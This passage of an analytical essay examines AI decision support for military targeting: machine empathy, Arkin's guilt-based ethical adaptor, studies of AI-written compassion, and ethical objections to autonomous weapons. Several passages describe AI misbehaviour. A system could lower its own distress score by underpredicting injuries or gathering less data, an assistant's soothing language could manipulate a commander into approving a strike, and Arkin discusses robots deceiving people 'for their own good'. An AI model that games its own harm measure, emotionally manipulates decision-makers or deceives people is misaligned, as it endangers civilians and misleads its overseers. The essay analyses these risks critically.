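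Involving more people in an order also raises the chance that someone will object. Suppose an order to attack a crowded building passes through three people, each of whom has a 20% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If software takes over the work of two of them, the chance falls to 20%. These numbers are invented, and real colleagues influence one another, so the true chance of an objection could be much lower. Some objections would also be mistaken and leave the enemy free to kill other people.

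With decision support, a person still gives the order, so an armed force can have both the software's consistency and a person's capacity to refuse. It can use software to count everyone near a target and still show the commander those people. The danger is that the software hides the details that might have moved the commander to refuse. Automation bias makes this worse, since a reviewer who feels uneasy may assume that the system has already considered whatever troubles them.

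## What empathy could mean in a machine

In an invented example, staff find the commander of an armed group asleep in his flat and propose hitting the flat with a small missile. Nine neighbours are at home in the building, and staff expect the strike to kill two of them. The commander will probably drive alone to a meeting the next afternoon, when a strike would endanger hardly anyone else, but he may change his plans and escape.

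People could mean different things by a decision-support system with empathy for civilians. The system might predict what civilians would suffer and report it to staff. It might contain a variable that changes its recommendations the way guilt or concern would change a person's. Or it might actually feel concern, which would require it to have experiences. Engineers can build the prediction and the variable without settling whether a machine can feel anything.

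### Predicting fear, injury and bereavement

A system that predicts suffering performs part of cognitive empathy. Models of weapon effects can roughly estimate the chance of injury in each room of a building. A program that also had family records could estimate bereavement, which the US casualty worksheet leaves out.

Suppose a couple live next door to the commander, and their two children are staying with a grandmother across town. Each parent has a 40% chance of dying, so the casualty estimate for their flat is 0.8 expected deaths, whether or not the parents' chances are independent. If they are independent, the children have a 16% chance of losing both parents (0.4 × 0.4). If the parents sleep in the same room and would either both die or both survive, that chance is 40%.

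Fear is harder to predict. A program could guess that people who have heard drones every night for a month are afraid, but staff could not check the guess from the air. A fear score of 7 out of 10 would suggest more precision than the guess has.

These predictions protect the neighbours only if they affect the decision. A planning program could report a 40% chance of orphaning two children and still rank the night strike first, because its scoring rule counts only the chance of killing the commander.

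### Arkin and Ulam's ethical adaptor

In *An ethical adaptor*, Arkin and Ulam (2009) proposed a variable that would change a robot's behaviour as guilt changes a person's. They designed it for the same autonomous weapons as the ethical governor, which checks an attack before it happens. The adaptor responds to the harm afterwards. A decision-support system could use the same method by removing weapons from the options it recommends.

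Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the steps. After an attack, the robot estimates the casualties and damage from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground. It compares this harm with the estimate it made before firing. If the harm exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the robot adds to its guilt total:

guilt added = *a* × (weighted harm + operator criticism − threshold)

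The factor *a* is 1 for missions of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. Criticism from an operator can also raise the total.

Each class of weapon has its own limit, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest limits. When the total passes a class's limit, the adaptor switches off that class for the rest of the mission. The total never falls during a mission. At the maximum, the robot cannot use any weapons but can still do reconnaissance. Operators can override the adaptor if they accept responsibility and a later review.

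The adaptor therefore gives a robot a limited power to refuse. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports that 59% of respondents to the project's online survey thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical.

#### A run with the published weights

The designers tested the adaptor in simulation with these weights, which they call arbitrary:

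| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 |

In one scenario, an unmanned helicopter on a mission of medium importance carries guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit and expects no civilian harm, but two civilians die and a civilian building is badly damaged. The designers leave out the threshold and operator criticism, and calculate:

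0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The two deaths count as one unit of excess because the designers treat them as an underestimate of one level. Counting each unexpected death separately would have given a result of 95.25.

The total of 57.75 passes the limit for bombs, so the helicopter has to use a missile for its next attack. That attack also kills more civilians than expected. The total reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor switches off the remaining weapons.

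Suppose the missile strike on the sleeping commander comes second, after the bombing that added 57.75. The table uses the published weights, counts any underestimate of deaths as one level, and assumes no excess structural damage and no criticism.

| Deaths expected | Actual deaths | Deaths recorded | Guilt added | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 57.75 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 41.25 | 99 |
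| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 57.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 57.75 |

If all five deaths are recorded, the total rises to 99, one point short of disarming the helicopter completely. If three bodies are under rubble and nobody reports them, the strike adds nothing to the total. Israeli intelligence sources said the army did not count the civilian dead after its strikes in Gaza. An adaptor that relied on such an army's records would add no guilt for the uncounted deaths unless an operator criticised the strikes.

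Deaths that staff expect add no guilt either. If fifty strikes each killed two civilians, as estimated, 100 people would die and the guilt total would stay at zero. The designers rely on the governor to block attacks that are expected to cause too much harm. But a person who had approved those fifty strikes might become more reluctant to approve another, and the adaptor doesn't represent that reluctance.

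#### What the weights imply

A single friendly casualty disarms the robot at once, but two unexpected civilian deaths and a ruined building do not. Importance also reduces guilt twice, because an important target raises the amount of harm allowed and an important mission reduces the guilt for any harm beyond that amount. If each attack did as much harm as the first bombing, a robot would lose all its weapons after two attacks on a mission of low or medium importance, and after three on a mission of high importance.

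Switching off the bombs reduces the danger to people near the next target but does not correct the cause of the error. If an outdated record led to the first strike, the robot could hit another wrongly listed building with a smaller weapon. The designers planned a post-mission review that would produce new prohibitions, but they had not built it.

Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot that can stop using its weapons after causing unexpected harm is better than one that cannot. That is reasonable if the adaptor supplements other checks. But the adaptor could make civilians less safe if operators took a low guilt total as evidence that few civilians had died.

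The designers say that the robot does not feel guilt. They did not model compassion because they found few models of it to build on. They argue that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war still shows compassion, since much of it is already written into those laws. The case of the sleeping commander shows the limit of this argument. The law may permit the night strike if waiting risks losing him, but compassion would still be a reason to wait for the car.

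*Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* uses Arkin's robot architecture as an example of a system without full moral autonomy. The paper argues that such autonomy would need a motivational component, so that the machine's appraisals came from its own orientation. In later work for DARPA, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues take a different approach. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* proposes scoring a weapon's legal and ethical readiness in simulated missions before deployment, and includes no guilt variable.

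### Machines that can be harmed

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that a machine's motivation to avoid harming others has to come from vulnerability. In their view, a machine that understands or performs empathy but has no equivalent of feeling will tend towards sociopathic behaviour. They want to give AI an artificial vulnerability, so that it has a welfare of its own and harm to others can matter to it.

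One of them, Kingson Man, later tested part of this idea in a simulation. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, created two simple agents that each need energy. One has food, and the other can eat only if the first passes it some. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it eats. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

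The agent with the food learns by trial and error to reduce its "drive", a number that rises when its energy is low. In one version it can also see its partner's energy. In another it can't see it, but half of the partner's drive is added to its own:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

Agents that only observed their partner's need rarely passed food, but agents whose own drive included their partner's drive passed it often, and both partners survived much longer. Agents that observed the need and also shared the drive learned to pass food when the partner needed it most.

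In a harder version, the agent had to carry the food along a track and infer its partner's energy from an outward expression. Pairs lasted about 350 steps when the agent only inferred its partner's need, about 2,100 when its drive included its partner's drive, and at least 2,600 when it did both.

Yoshida and Man show that an agent concerned only with its own energy always does best by eating, so seeing its partner's need gave it no reason to share. Adding the partner's drive gave it a reason. This result supports the claim that recognising suffering is not enough to produce help. It is weaker evidence that a machine must be vulnerable, because the added term is just a weight on another agent's welfare. An agent with only that term and no needs of its own would pass food every time.

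Someone who favors making machines vulnerable could reply that a machine with needs of its own can learn from them what harm is like. The simulation offers some support, because the agents learned to read their partner's expressions by studying their own. But the simulation gave both agents identical ways of expressing need. A targeting system does not have a body like those of the people next door to the commander, and it cannot see their expressions through a wall.

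In the commander's case, a system whose drive rose with the neighbours' predicted injuries might favour waiting for the car. Unless its designers prevented it, the system could also lower its drive by predicting fewer injuries or collecting less information about the building. A vulnerable weapon would also have a reason to protect itself, which undermines Arkin's argument that a robot can risk destruction while it checks a target. If the weapon used the simulation's weight, it would count its own need twice as heavily as someone else's.

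Nothing in the simulation shows that the agents felt anything. Their distress was a number, as guilt is in the adaptor. Felt concern would require experience, and there is no accepted test for experience in a machine. An armed force that ordered a system with felt concern could check how the system behaved, but not whether it felt concern.

### Why people find AI replies compassionate

Language models can produce convincing expressions of concern. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) asked 556 people to compare written replies to descriptions of happy or painful experiences. A version of GPT-4 wrote some of the replies, and the rest came from members of the public selected for their compassionate replies or from trained crisis-line volunteers. Participants rated the compassion of the replies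 from 1 to 5.

| Experiment | Human writers | Did participants know who wrote each reply? | Human replies | AI replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected members of the public | No | 3.50 | 4.08 |
| 2 | Selected members of the public | Half did | 3.60 | 4.06 |
| 3 | Crisis-line volunteers | Half did | 3.47 | 4.08 |
| 4 | Crisis-line volunteers | Yes | 3.41 | 3.91 |

Labelling the replies reduced the AI's advantage but did not remove it. In the third experiment, the gap was 0.83 points without labels and 0.38 with them. However, the participants judged messages to other people, and only five crisis-line volunteers took part. Those volunteers normally help people by telephone, so a written test may understate their ability.

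In health care, *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* reports that evaluators who did not know the source rated AI replies as more empathic than practitioners' in 13 of 15 comparisons. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes one study in which 64 patients gave ChatGPT's answers an average empathy score of 4.18 out of 5 and physicians' answers 2.70. But most comparisons use only text, and many rely on unvalidated measures and on raters other than the patient, according to *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*.

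People do not necessarily want empathy from a machine, even when they like its replies. In four studies reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether to get a reply from a human or an AI before reading it. They chose a human between 57% and 62% of the time, but rated the AI replies higher. In the last study, the replies were about events in the participants' own lives.

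#### Why the wording is weak evidence of concern

Developers train language models to give answers that people rate highly, so a model would produce warm replies whether or not it had any concern for the reader. The studies measure how well models produce such replies, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues write that AI does not experience empathy.

*Empathy AI in healthcare* gives an example of compassionate wording without help. In the reply that raters found most compassionate, Claude played a hospital team member answering a patient frustrated by a long wait. It offered a blanket, water and snacks, and promised to "personally keep you updated". This was a written exercise, so there was no patient to receive any of this.

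A targeting assistant could likewise write a moving paragraph about the commander's neighbours and then recommend the night strike. To check whether the neighbours affected the recommendation, testers would have to change the facts about them and see whether the recommendation changed. The same applies to any reason a model gives.

One reply is that what the machine feels does not matter. Wenger and colleagues describe the view that empathy should be judged by its effect on the person who receives it. If a message makes a lonely person feel understood, it has helped, whatever produced it. A similar argument applies to people at risk in a war. The neighbours are better off if an unfeeling program recommends waiting for the car than if an officer grieves for them but approves the missile strike.

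This reply is persuasive, but it doesn't support judging a targeting system by its wording. The message itself helps the lonely person, but the neighbours will never read what the assistant writes about them. Only the recommendation and the commander's decision can help them. If conduct is what matters, testers should measure how often a system recommends avoidable harm and how it behaves when its records are wrong.

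Felt concern could still matter indirectly if it made good conduct more reliable in situations nobody had planned for. Orwell's refusal to shoot is an example. But nobody has shown that a machine has feelings, so it is unknown whether machine feelings would have the same effect.

### Software that supports a commander's empathy

Software could also help a person feel concern without having any itself. Before deciding whether to approve the strike, the commander would see who lives in the building and what the attack would probably do to them. For the flat next door, the display might show that a nurse and her husband have slept there every night this week, that their two children are with a grandmother, and that the children have a 40% chance of losing both parents. It would also show where this information came from and how old it was.

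Such a display could restore some of the detail that a one-page target summary removes. It would also bring back the biases of empathy, so for every option staff would need to describe everyone in the same way, including people whose names they did not know. A fair display would also cover the people the enemy commander might kill if he escaped, though that estimate would be more speculative.

Building the display would also require detailed records of families and their movements, which an army could equally use to attack men at home.

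It is unclear whether any armed force has tried a display of this kind, though some American projects come close. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence's two AI tools inform staff about civilians near a target, which is less than showing a commander the people in each flat and what they would lose. Arkin's Army-funded project was meant to warn military decision-makers in the field about the possible ethical consequences of tactical actions. His robot architecture was a simulated prototype. A commander warned that an action may break a rule would still learn little about the people it would harm.

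#### Displays that manipulate or reassure

A display designed to stir a commander's emotions can also push them toward the wrong decision. Staff who wanted a strike approved could show photographs of people the enemy had killed and give only a number for the people living near the target. Staff who opposed the strike could do the reverse, and either selection could mislead the commander even if every photograph were genuine.

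Emotional language from the software could be harder to resist. An assistant might write that it understands how painful the decision is and that the team has done everything possible to protect the families. This might comfort a hesitant commander, who might then stop asking questions even if nobody had checked whether the target would be alone in a car the next day. Labeling the text as AI-generated might not be enough protection, since participants in the compassion experiments preferred AI replies even when they knew the source. However, those experiments measured only how people rated the replies, so they don't show whether such replies would change a decision.

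Arkin and colleagues discuss robots that deceive people for their own good, for example to calm a panicking victim during a rescue. They argue that a robot may sometimes need to deceive people to act morally, but they call for public discussion of whether to regulate this. In targeting, the software calms the commander, but the people in danger are the civilians living near the target, and the commander's unease may be the last thing protecting them.

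An armed force could forbid its software to express sympathy or regret, and require it to cite a source for every statement about the people at risk. The force could also keep a copy of what the commander saw. If a strike killed five neighbours instead of the expected two, investigators could then check whether the display had left out anyone the staff knew about.

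## Whether automated systems should weigh human suffering

A planning program could only describe the harm each option would do, or it could also weigh that harm and recommend an option. People who want software to weigh suffering mostly argue that this would save lives or reveal hidden trade-offs. Opponents argue that a person should make the decision to kill, and some would hold this view even if a machine made fewer mistakes.

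An invented case helps to test these views. An armed group has parked a rocket launcher in a yard beside a house. In 20 minutes the crew will fire one rocket at a town, then drive onto an open road and fire the rest. The commander can strike now, wait for the launcher to reach the road, or not strike at all.

| Option | Civilians the strike would kill | Civilians the rockets would kill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
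| Strike now | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Strike on the road | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Do not strike | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Given the same estimates, a program that scores only the rockets stopped will recommend striking now. One that counts only the civilians its own side kills will recommend not striking, and one that counts every civilian death will recommend the road.

### Arguments for weighing harm

The simplest argument concerns programs that already rank options:

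1. A program that ranks options uses a scoring rule.
2. If the rule has no term for civilian harm, no amount of harm can change the ranking.
3. Civilian harm should be able to change which option comes first.

A program that ranks military options should take harm to people into account. Without a harm term, a program that ranks an immediate strike on a house first would still rank it first if 40 people were inside.

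The argument is sound, but it applies only to programs that rank options. An armed force could also address it by forbidding the program to rank, or by setting a limit on harm instead of giving it a weight. Defenders of a ranking that leaves out harm could reply that the commander will consider the harm afterwards. That works if the commander sees every option. But if the program shows only its top three out of several hundred, it may already have discarded the least harmful ones.

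Another argument for giving a system an explicit weight for civilian harm is that people can inspect it. A commander who accepts four civilian deaths in one strike and refuses two in a similar one may not notice the inconsistency. If the trade-off is a number in a file, a lawyer or a parliamentary committee can ask who chose it and why. This scrutiny matters because experts disagreed so widely in the experiment by Statman and colleagues.

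Inspectors need access to check how a system weighs civilian harm, but a language model contains no explicit weight for them to read. Armed forces also have a reason to keep a weight or limit secret. An enemy who knew that a program rejected any strike expected to kill more than five civilians could keep six civilians beside every launcher. Inspectors with security clearance could review these values without making them public. They would still have to check the data, because a sensible weight doesn't protect civilians who are missing from it.

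#### Arkin's argument from outcomes

Arkin argues that a machine without fear or anger could protect civilians better than soldiers do. According to Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, he expects such a machine to perform better than the average soldier, not to be morally perfect.

His argument depends on a moral premise and a factual one. The moral premise is that a soldier's feelings protect civilians only by changing what the soldier does, so a machine that spares more people is better even if it feels nothing. The factual premise is that such a machine is possible.

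The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and is free of negative emotions. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), he would permit an autonomous weapon only where it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do. He thinks this may happen fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities.

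Heller puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) puts it on opponents, who must show that their objections outweigh what it considers strong moral reasons for developing autonomous weapons. Heller's position is more reasonable as long as the public evidence neither confirms nor refutes that AI reduces harm.

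The moral premise that militaries should use a system that reliably spares more people is hard to reject outright. Someone who refused such a system would have to explain to the additional victims' families why a human decision was worth their deaths. But the argument also depends on how people measure success. Heller measures legal compliance, and acknowledges that compliance is not obviously the best way to minimise civilian casualties. A system could comply with every rule and still cause more deaths by finding more lawful targets. Anyone who defends a system by its outcomes therefore has to count all the deaths in a campaign, including those from lawful strikes.

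### The dignity objection

Heyns (2017), a human-rights lawyer, calls killing by autonomous weapons "death by algorithm". Sharkey (2018) lists him and the philosopher Peter Asaro among those who argue that such weapons violate human dignity. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Nobody may treat a person as a mere object.
2. A decision to kill treats the victim as an object unless whoever makes it can understand the value of a human life.
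3. A machine cannot understand this.

On this view, a machine's decision to kill wrongs even an enemy soldier who is a lawful target. Heyns adds that a person facing a machine cannot make even a futile appeal to the enemy's humanity. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who say more bluntly that giving a programmed machine the ability to "decide" to kill abandons the concept of dignity.

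Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that campaigners should rely on this kind of objection because better technology cannot remove it. The objection that machines confuse civilians with soldiers would no longer hold if machines could tell them apart. That objection also implies that machines may kill soldiers as long as they spare civilians, which Rosert and Sauer reject.

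Autonomous weapons are not the only weapons that give people no chance to appeal, since a family being bombed or shelled cannot plead with the attackers either. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it matters so much whether a human or a machine kills a soldier. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, opponents have not agreed on any feature that all autonomous weapons share, that no other weapon has, and that always violates dignity.

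*Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) argues that the affront of an autonomous weapon lies in how it chooses its target, since its explosion may have the same physical effect as an artillery shell's. Unlike a shell, the weapon selects a person, and it does so without being able to assess that person's moral worth.

This answer works better for people who are targets than for bystanders. No one believes that the residents beside the launcher deserve to be attacked. A human commander who orders the immediate strike also weighs their lives against a gain, and decides that stopping the rockets is worth their deaths. If the calculation itself violated dignity, the legal rule of proportionality would too. The objection must therefore be to having the calculation done by something that does not understand death.

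Letting a machine choose military strikes can be degrading to the people at risk, which is a reason against it, but they could also have reasons to accept it. Suppose each resident of a district has a 1% chance of dying if commanders choose the strikes and a 0.5% chance if a program does. A resident could find the program degrading and still prefer it because it halves their risk of dying.

### The German rulings on hijacked aircraft and automated cars

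A German law that took effect in 2005 allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner that was about to be used to kill people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the provision down on 15 February 2006. It held that the constitution did not allow the federal government to use the military in this way, and that shooting down the airliner would violate the passengers' right to life and their dignity, because the state would be using their deaths as a means of saving others.

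The court rejected the argument that the passengers would soon die anyway, because the constitution protects life regardless of how long a person has left to live. It also doubted that officials could learn enough about events on board in the few minutes available. It did not consider it a violation of human dignity to shoot down a plane that carried only the attackers.

A minister, not a computer, would have given the order, presumably with great distress, but the court still found that the order would violate the passengers' dignity. The court reasoned that dignity depended on what the state did to people, so involving a human decision-maker does not remove the problem. The ruling gives little support to the view that only machines create it.

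In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry applied similar ideas to automated driving. For unavoidable accidents, it prohibited any choice based on personal features such as age or sex. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It added that people who create the risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

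These rules are consistent if the commission's general programming lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in danger. A pedestrian has reason to want cars that brake early, even if one later hits her, but no such reason to want a car that swerves into her to save two other people. Eggert, a philosopher at Oxford, notes that the debates about automated cars and autonomous weapons both set the hope of fewer deaths against the fear of calculated sacrifice.

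Choosing an hour when few people are near a target resembles general programming, because it lowers the danger to everyone who lives there. Striking the launcher now would kill four people in a house to save seven in a town, which is much closer to what the court prohibited. But the court was ruling on emergencies outside war. If armed forces applied its reasoning literally, they could carry out almost no attack they expected to kill a civilian, although the law of war permits some of these attacks.

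The comparison with cars is also limited because road users share both the risks and the benefits of safer traffic, while the family beside the launcher may gain nothing from its destruction. The German rules therefore support software that minimises harm once a commander has chosen an aim, but offer much less support for software that decides how many civilian lives the aim is worth.

### Acting for moral reasons

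The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection that would apply even to a machine that never made a factual mistake. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), they thought existing objections either depended on faults engineers could fix or were so broad that they also applied to driverless cars.

"Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) argues that whoever decides to kill should do so for the right reasons. On this view, a machine can produce the same decision as a good soldier, but it cannot treat anything as a reason, because it has no attitudes towards the facts it processes. The paper compares the machine to a sociopathic soldier who follows every rule and kills only lawful targets. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to war,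 even though nobody could fault his conduct.

The people in the launcher's yard might see it differently. They would have good reason to prefer an indifferent soldier who never hit the wrong house to a decent one who sometimes did. Purves and his colleagues say their objection always counts against using an autonomous weapon, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

Defenders of these weapons can also point out that a bomb has no reasons either, and that the reasons come from the commander who uses it. This reply is convincing when the commander has chosen the target, but weaker when the commander has only released a machine into an area, because the order to "destroy enemy vehicles" is not a reason for killing one particular driver.

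### Responsibility for the decision

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons could leave nobody responsible for an unlawful death. If a weapon chose an unexpected target, its programmers could not have foreseen the choice, the commander could not have controlled it, and punishing the machine would make no sense. Sparrow thinks that fighting a war justly requires someone to be answerable for each such death, so he concludes that armed forces should not use these weapons.

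Heller and the ethicist Deane Baker reply that the machine does not really decide anything, because it carries out rules people gave it. Renic and Schwarz quote the lawyer Thompson Chengeta, who answers that people who design a machine to make every critical decision have delegated the legal and ethical judgement to it. Renic and Schwarz add that developers train modern systems on data, so the people who deploy one may not know what rules it follows.

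States could assign responsibility in advance, much as the law makes employers answer for some of their employees' mistakes. This would give victims someone to hold to account. But treating a commander as a criminal for an error nobody could have anticipated would be unfair.

Human bureaucracies also spread responsibility across many people. In the Minab case, the analyst who reportedly noticed changes to the site and the staff who later used the old record could each plausibly blame someone else. Recording the weight given to human suffering, with the name of the officer who approved it, might make responsibility clearer than leaving it to an unwritten judgement shared among staff.

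### The danger of dispassionate killing

Arkin regards a machine's lack of passion as an advantage, but Renic and Schwarz see a danger in it. They accept that fear and hatred cause atrocities, but argue that some of the worst killing in modern history was cold and methodical, and that autonomous weapons encourage this kind of violence.

They begin by arguing that systematic killing sorts the people targeted into fixed categories and hides the differences that might have saved them. In the Second Boer War, British forces swept the country in organised drives and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, and troops often treated anyone in ordinary peasant clothes as a possible enemy. An intelligence source said that analysts in the US drone programme called a person a "selector" instead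 of using his name.

Renic and Schwarz then turn to the people who do the killing, using a 1973 account by the psychologist Herbert Kelman. He identified three processes that weaken moral restraint:

- **Authorization:** people defer to an authority that has approved the violence.
- **Routinization:** they divide the work into procedures, which leaves few moments at which anyone has to make a moral choice.
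- **Dehumanization:** they stop seeing the victims as people to whom moral rules apply.

Renic and Schwarz think software can take on the role of the authority, because operators rarely understand it well enough to challenge it. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) uses Kelman's account to explain a related risk, moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to make moral judgements.

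Renic and Schwarz say they do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide. Still, human organisations carried out all the killing in their examples, some of it long before computers. The examples show that an army doesn't need AI to kill impersonally, so banning AI would not remove the danger. The American body count rewarded commanders for enemy deaths, while nobody ever fully counted the civilians killed. A score that penalised civilian deaths would at least have given commanders a reason to avoid them.

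Heller says his critics' belief that humans are more humane than machines is an assumption that no evidence could disprove. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Schwarz and Renic call humanity an endless disappointment in war, but suspect that "we will miss it when it is gone". Heller's criticism is partly fair, since the history does not show that machines would do worse. But researchers could test the claim about routine by checking whether officers accept more civilian harm after approving a thousand of a machine's targets than after approving ten.

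### Which objections apply to decision support

According to the Blog of the APA, machines in many current weapon systems observe, interpret and act, while a person decides whom to target. Decision-support systems also leave that choice to a person, so most of the objections apply to them only under certain conditions.

| Objection | Autonomous weapons | Decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Applies whenever the machine selects a person | Applies if human approval is a formality |
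| Moral reasons | Applies to every such decision | Applies if the recommendation is the commander's only reason |
| Responsibility | Possibly nobody is responsible | Someone approves, but may not have been able to detect the error |
| Dispassion | Applies to those who design and deploy the weapon | Also applies to those who review and approve targets |

A supervisor could check whether a commander's approval is more than a formality by asking the commander to explain a strike without mentioning the program's ranking. A commander who can say who lives in the house, what the rockets would do and why waiting is worse has made the decision. If the commander can say only that the program ranked the strike first, the objections about dignity and moral reasons apply almost as strongly as they would to an autonomous weapon.

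A good explanation may still rest on false data. Human Rights Watch warns that decision-makers may be applying the law to an account of the situation that they cannot check. The ICRC insists that people remain legally responsible whatever software they use, but acknowledges that how they use it may make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce.

The objection about dispassion may apply more strongly to decision support than to autonomous weapons, because routine affects the people who approve targets, and autonomous weapons need fewer such people. In Tank's *Elke Schwarz*, Schwarz argues that systems such as Lavender and the Gospel place people in an accelerated chain of action that erodes moral restraint. The Army targeter who found himself repeatedly clicking "accept" is a small example of what she fears. Heller replies that if software identifies targets more accurately, it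 helps its users more than it hampers them, and that only evidence can settle whether it helps or hampers them more.

### Designs that limit the machine's role

Some designs would use software to protect civilians without letting it choose a strike. None of them is neutral when every option costs lives.

#### Report harm but do not rank

The ICRC urges particular caution about tools that recommend actions or make predictions. It contrasts software that labels a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle with software that also advises hitting it with artillery. A report-only system would show the commander the estimates for the launcher but would not rank the options. The commander would have to decide whether saving seven people in the town justified killing four in the house. Leaving that decision to the commander fits the objections about dignity and moral reasons better than having the system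 rank the options.

The designers would still influence the decision by choosing what to report. If they left out deaths from the rockets, not striking would appear to lead to no deaths. If they showed only the totals, the commander could not see how many people the strike itself would kill.

Long lists are another problem. Six weapons, eight release times and ten aim points give 480 possible strikes, and nobody can compare that many in 20 minutes. The program could shorten the list without weighing one kind of harm against another. It would remove an option only if another was at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. For example, it could remove a larger bomb that would kill six people in the house and stop no more rockets than the missile that would kill four. It would keep all three options in the launcher table, because choosing any one over another means fewer deaths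 in one column and more in another.

A system that only reports harm to civilians cannot stop a commander who doesn't care about it, and one who does care may take so long to decide whether to strike an enemy launcher that it fires first.

#### Veto but never approve

A veto-only program can block a strike but cannot authorise one. A strike then goes ahead only if the commander approves it and the program does not block it, so either can stop a strike that the other wrongly allowed.

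Suppose the program blocks any strike expected to kill more than three civilians. It would block the immediate strike on the launcher but let the commander strike it later on the road. If the crew were going to fire every rocket from the yard, the veto would save four people in the house, but seven would die in the town.

Someone who believes that killing is worse than failing to prevent a death could defend that result. Another defence is that an attacker's estimate of the lives a strike would save is often speculative. But the designers would need to state this view openly, since a program that can block attacks but not inaction always favours inaction.

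Staff may also treat the lack of a veto as approval, much as some reportedly relied on Maven to flag stale intelligence. The display would have to show which checks the program had made and which it could not make.

A narrower veto would avoid most of the moral weighing. The program could block a strike if the address was on the no-strike list or nobody had checked the building's use for years. This would have suited the planned attack in Minab, where staff had time to check. With the launcher, a half-hour check would have the same effect as refusing to strike. A senior officer could be allowed to override the veto and record the reason, but frequent false alarms would soon make overriding it routine.

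#### Raise an estimate but never lower it

Under a one-way rule, software could raise the staff's casualty estimate but never lower it. If the staff estimated four deaths and the program detected more phones in the house than expected, it could raise the estimate to seven. If it detected fewer, the estimate would stay at four. This would prevent a program from making a strike look acceptable by classifying a neighbourhood as nearly empty, as the occupancy formula reportedly did in Gaza.

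The rule would also make the estimates too high on average. Suppose the correct number is four, and the program is equally likely to estimate two or six. The final estimate would be four half the time and six the other half, for an average of five. With two independent programs like this, the average would rise to 5.5.

Overestimating the deaths from a strike does little harm if the commander can choose a safer strike, but it can lead to more deaths if the only alternative is not to strike. If the program wrongly raised the estimate for the house from four to eight, and the road was not an option, a commander trying to minimise total deaths would choose not to strike, and three more people would die than if the house had been hit. Applying the one-way rule to the town's casualties as well would not solve this, because raising that estimate would make the strike look more attractive.

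The rule could also direct strikes towards people who are missing from the data. A program can raise an estimate only where it has signs of people, such as phone signals. If two streets are equally crowded but nobody on one of them can charge a phone, that street would keep the lower estimate, and the commander might choose to strike there.

An armed force could reduce these problems by showing commanders both estimates and using the higher one only to decide who must approve the strike. If the staff's estimate was four deaths in the house and the program's was eight, the decision would go to a more senior commander, who would have less than 20 minutes to work out which estimate to believe.
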